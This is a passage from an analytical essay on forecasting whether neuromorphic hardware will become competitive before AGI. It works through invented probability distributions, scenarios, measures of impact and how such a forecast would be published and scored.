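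On these numbers, the median date for AGI is in the early 2030s, and the median for the hardware is after 2045. The hardware still has about a one-in-seven chance of maturing in time, which a comparison of the medians would miss. **About four-fifths of that chance comes from worlds where AGI arrives after 2035 or never.** The 45% of worlds with AGI by 2030 contribute almost nothing, so it matters little whether the hardware's chance by 2030 is 3% or 6%.

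Other assumptions matter more. Moving ten points of AGI probability from "by 2030" to "later or never" raises the total to about 18%, as does moving ten points of hardware probability from "later or never" to 2031–35 or counting half the ties in the last row.

A platform would also need a rule for cases where neither technology arrives. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* asks a similar question, whether a simulated human brain will be the first human-level digital intelligence. It originally resolved as no if neither existed by 2060, but an October 2018 edit changed this to "ambiguous", which voids the question. In the illustration, both dates fall in the last period 8.25% of the time. Voiding the question in all of those cases would raise the forecast from 14.2% to 15.4% without any new evidence. The change is small here, but it would be large for someone who thinks both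 technologies are far off.

Forecasters gave brain emulation little chance of coming first. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) shows 434 forecasters giving it a 1% chance, beside an estimate of 2073 for the first full emulation. A commenter on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* put the chance at around 3%, and said most of it came from scenarios with longer timelines. As in the table, when a technology is well behind, its chance of arriving first depends mostly on the leader being delayed.

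### Scenarios

Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation, because automated research or a power shortage would change both dates. A single correlation can represent this, but it is hard to say where the correlation would come from. It is easier to describe a few scenarios and give each its own distributions. The four percentages in each cell below follow the same four periods, and again all of them are invented:

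| Scenario | Probability | AGI | Hardware | Hardware first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates research, including chip design | 50% | 80, 14, 4, 2 | 4, 14, 34, 48 | 5.6% |
| Steady progress | 25% | 18, 50, 22, 10 | 1, 6, 20, 73 | 8.5% |
| Conventional scaling stalls | 25% | 2, 22, 30, 46 | 3, 14, 32, 51 | 34.7% |

The weighted average of the scenarios reproduces the original two distributions, so any change in the result comes from the dependence between the dates. The overall chance that the hardware arrives before AGI is 13.6%, almost the same as before, but the chance differs widely between scenarios. Automated research makes the hardware most likely to be ready by 2035 but least likely to arrive first, because it speeds up AGI even more. The stall scenario has a quarter of the probability but contributes nearly two-thirds of the 13.6%, because it leaves more time for the hardware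 to mature.

A forecaster should therefore put most effort into the stall, where even the direction of some effects is unclear. Investors who had lost faith in GPUs might move their money to alternatives. If that changed the hardware's row to 5, 25, 40 and 30%, the overall chance would rise to about 18%. Or they might stop funding all AI chips, as many did with neural networks in earlier decades. If the hardware then matured no faster than under steady progress, the overall chance would be under 10%. An international halt to AI development would also delay AGI, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on efficient chips too, so it might also delay neuromorphic hardware.

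### Likelihood and impact

Neuromorphic hardware could arrive before AGI without mattering to it, and could still matter if it arrives afterward. A forecast should give a separate probability of impact for each case.

In the illustration, the hardware comes first in 14.2% of worlds. It becomes competitive by 2045 in 45%, so in the other 30.8% it arrives after AGI. If it changed something important in 30% of the first group and 10% of the second (more invented numbers), then

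*p* = 0.142 × 0.3 + 0.308 × 0.1 ≈ 7%

This *p* goes into the earlier test for early safety work, which required *p* × *q* × *V* to exceed 1. If *q*, the chance that early work achieves something nobody would otherwise have done in time, is 20%, *V* has to be above 68. But *q* is probably lower when AGI comes first, because AGI could do some of the same research. If *q* is 5% in those cases, the threshold for *V* rises back to about 100. The late-arrival route then accounts for nearly half of the probability that the hardware matters, but only about 15% of the value of acting early.

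"Changed something important" would fail the clairvoyance test, so a forecast also needs measurable proxies for impact. One is market share. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites an estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of AI-accelerator revenue. A 5% share for neuromorphic hardware would be a demanding threshold, because it equals a quarter of all non-GPU revenue, which includes Google's TPUs. A second proxy is whether any of the five largest AI developers depends on neuromorphic hardware for its best model. For monitoring, forecasters could ask whether a government will add spiking or analog chips to its export controls by a given year.

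### Publishing and scoring

Readers who disagree with a forecast should be able to change one input and see how the result changes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to replace the ten probabilities behind their estimate of AGI by 2043 with their own. They also described their past predictions and results in forecasting contests, which gives readers some idea of how far to trust them, although people choose which past predictions to mention. A forecast about neuromorphic hardware would need to include its definitions, both distributions, the scenario weights and the reasons for each number.

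It should also have fixed dates for updates, perhaps every six months, with extra ones when somebody meets a milestone or releases a new generation of chips. The probabilities can change even without news about chips. If 2030 ended with neither AGI nor competitive hardware, removing the years through 2030 from both distributions in the illustration would raise the chance that the hardware comes first from 14% to 22%. A forecaster who changes a definition should also keep updating the forecast under the old one, so that readers can tell whether the new definition alone explains a change in the forecast.

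The Brier score, the usual measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The crowd's 19% for Intel scored (1 − 0.19)² ≈ 0.66, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One such result is very weak evidence about skill. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 on average, and the gap would need more than 300 such questions to reach twice its standard error.

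The main forecast will have only one outcome, so we will never learn much from its score. That is a practical reason to include dozens of smaller questions about chips, benchmarks, orders and factories. We can use those to judge within a few years whether the forecasters are good at predicting hardware progress.

Incentives are a problem for questions that take longest to resolve. Parallel Forecast warns about questions where forecasters can score best by giving an answer they don't believe, such as whether the world will end, since no one could collect a reward for correctly saying yes. AGI questions have a weaker version of this problem, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 may not care much about winning points in 2045. Paying forecasters for their reasoning now, as well as for accuracy later, would help a little.

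### What would settle the objection

The objection would be seriously weakened if an independent test showed by about 2028 that the answer to the rewritten question is yes, with perhaps a threefold advantage in output per megawatt, and a large AI company then ordered the hardware in volume. Both would have to happen while AGI still looked some years away. In the illustration, passing the first milestone by 2029 raises the chance that the hardware comes first from 14% to only about 25%, if the AGI forecast stays the same. The orders matter because they would show that the hardware could reach data centres in time and that buyers thought the gain was worth the trouble of switching.

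A discovery about algorithms could more directly overturn a forecast that neuromorphic hardware will mature too slowly. If a clearly better way of learning turned out to be too expensive to run on GPUs at large scale, neuromorphic chips could matter by running it, even if they never beat GPUs on today's models. Somebody would have to demonstrate this on a working chip.

Confirmation is easier to recognise, but it comes late. If developers build AGI on conventional accelerators while the first milestone is still unmet, neuromorphic hardware was too slow to affect how AGI arrived. Missing the milestone in 2029 would be weaker evidence for the same conclusion and would lower the 14% to about 10%. Late hardware could still matter after either result. Ruling that out would require the chips to stay marginal for years after AGI, or to spread without making AI noticeably cheaper to run, easier to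 hide or harder to inspect.
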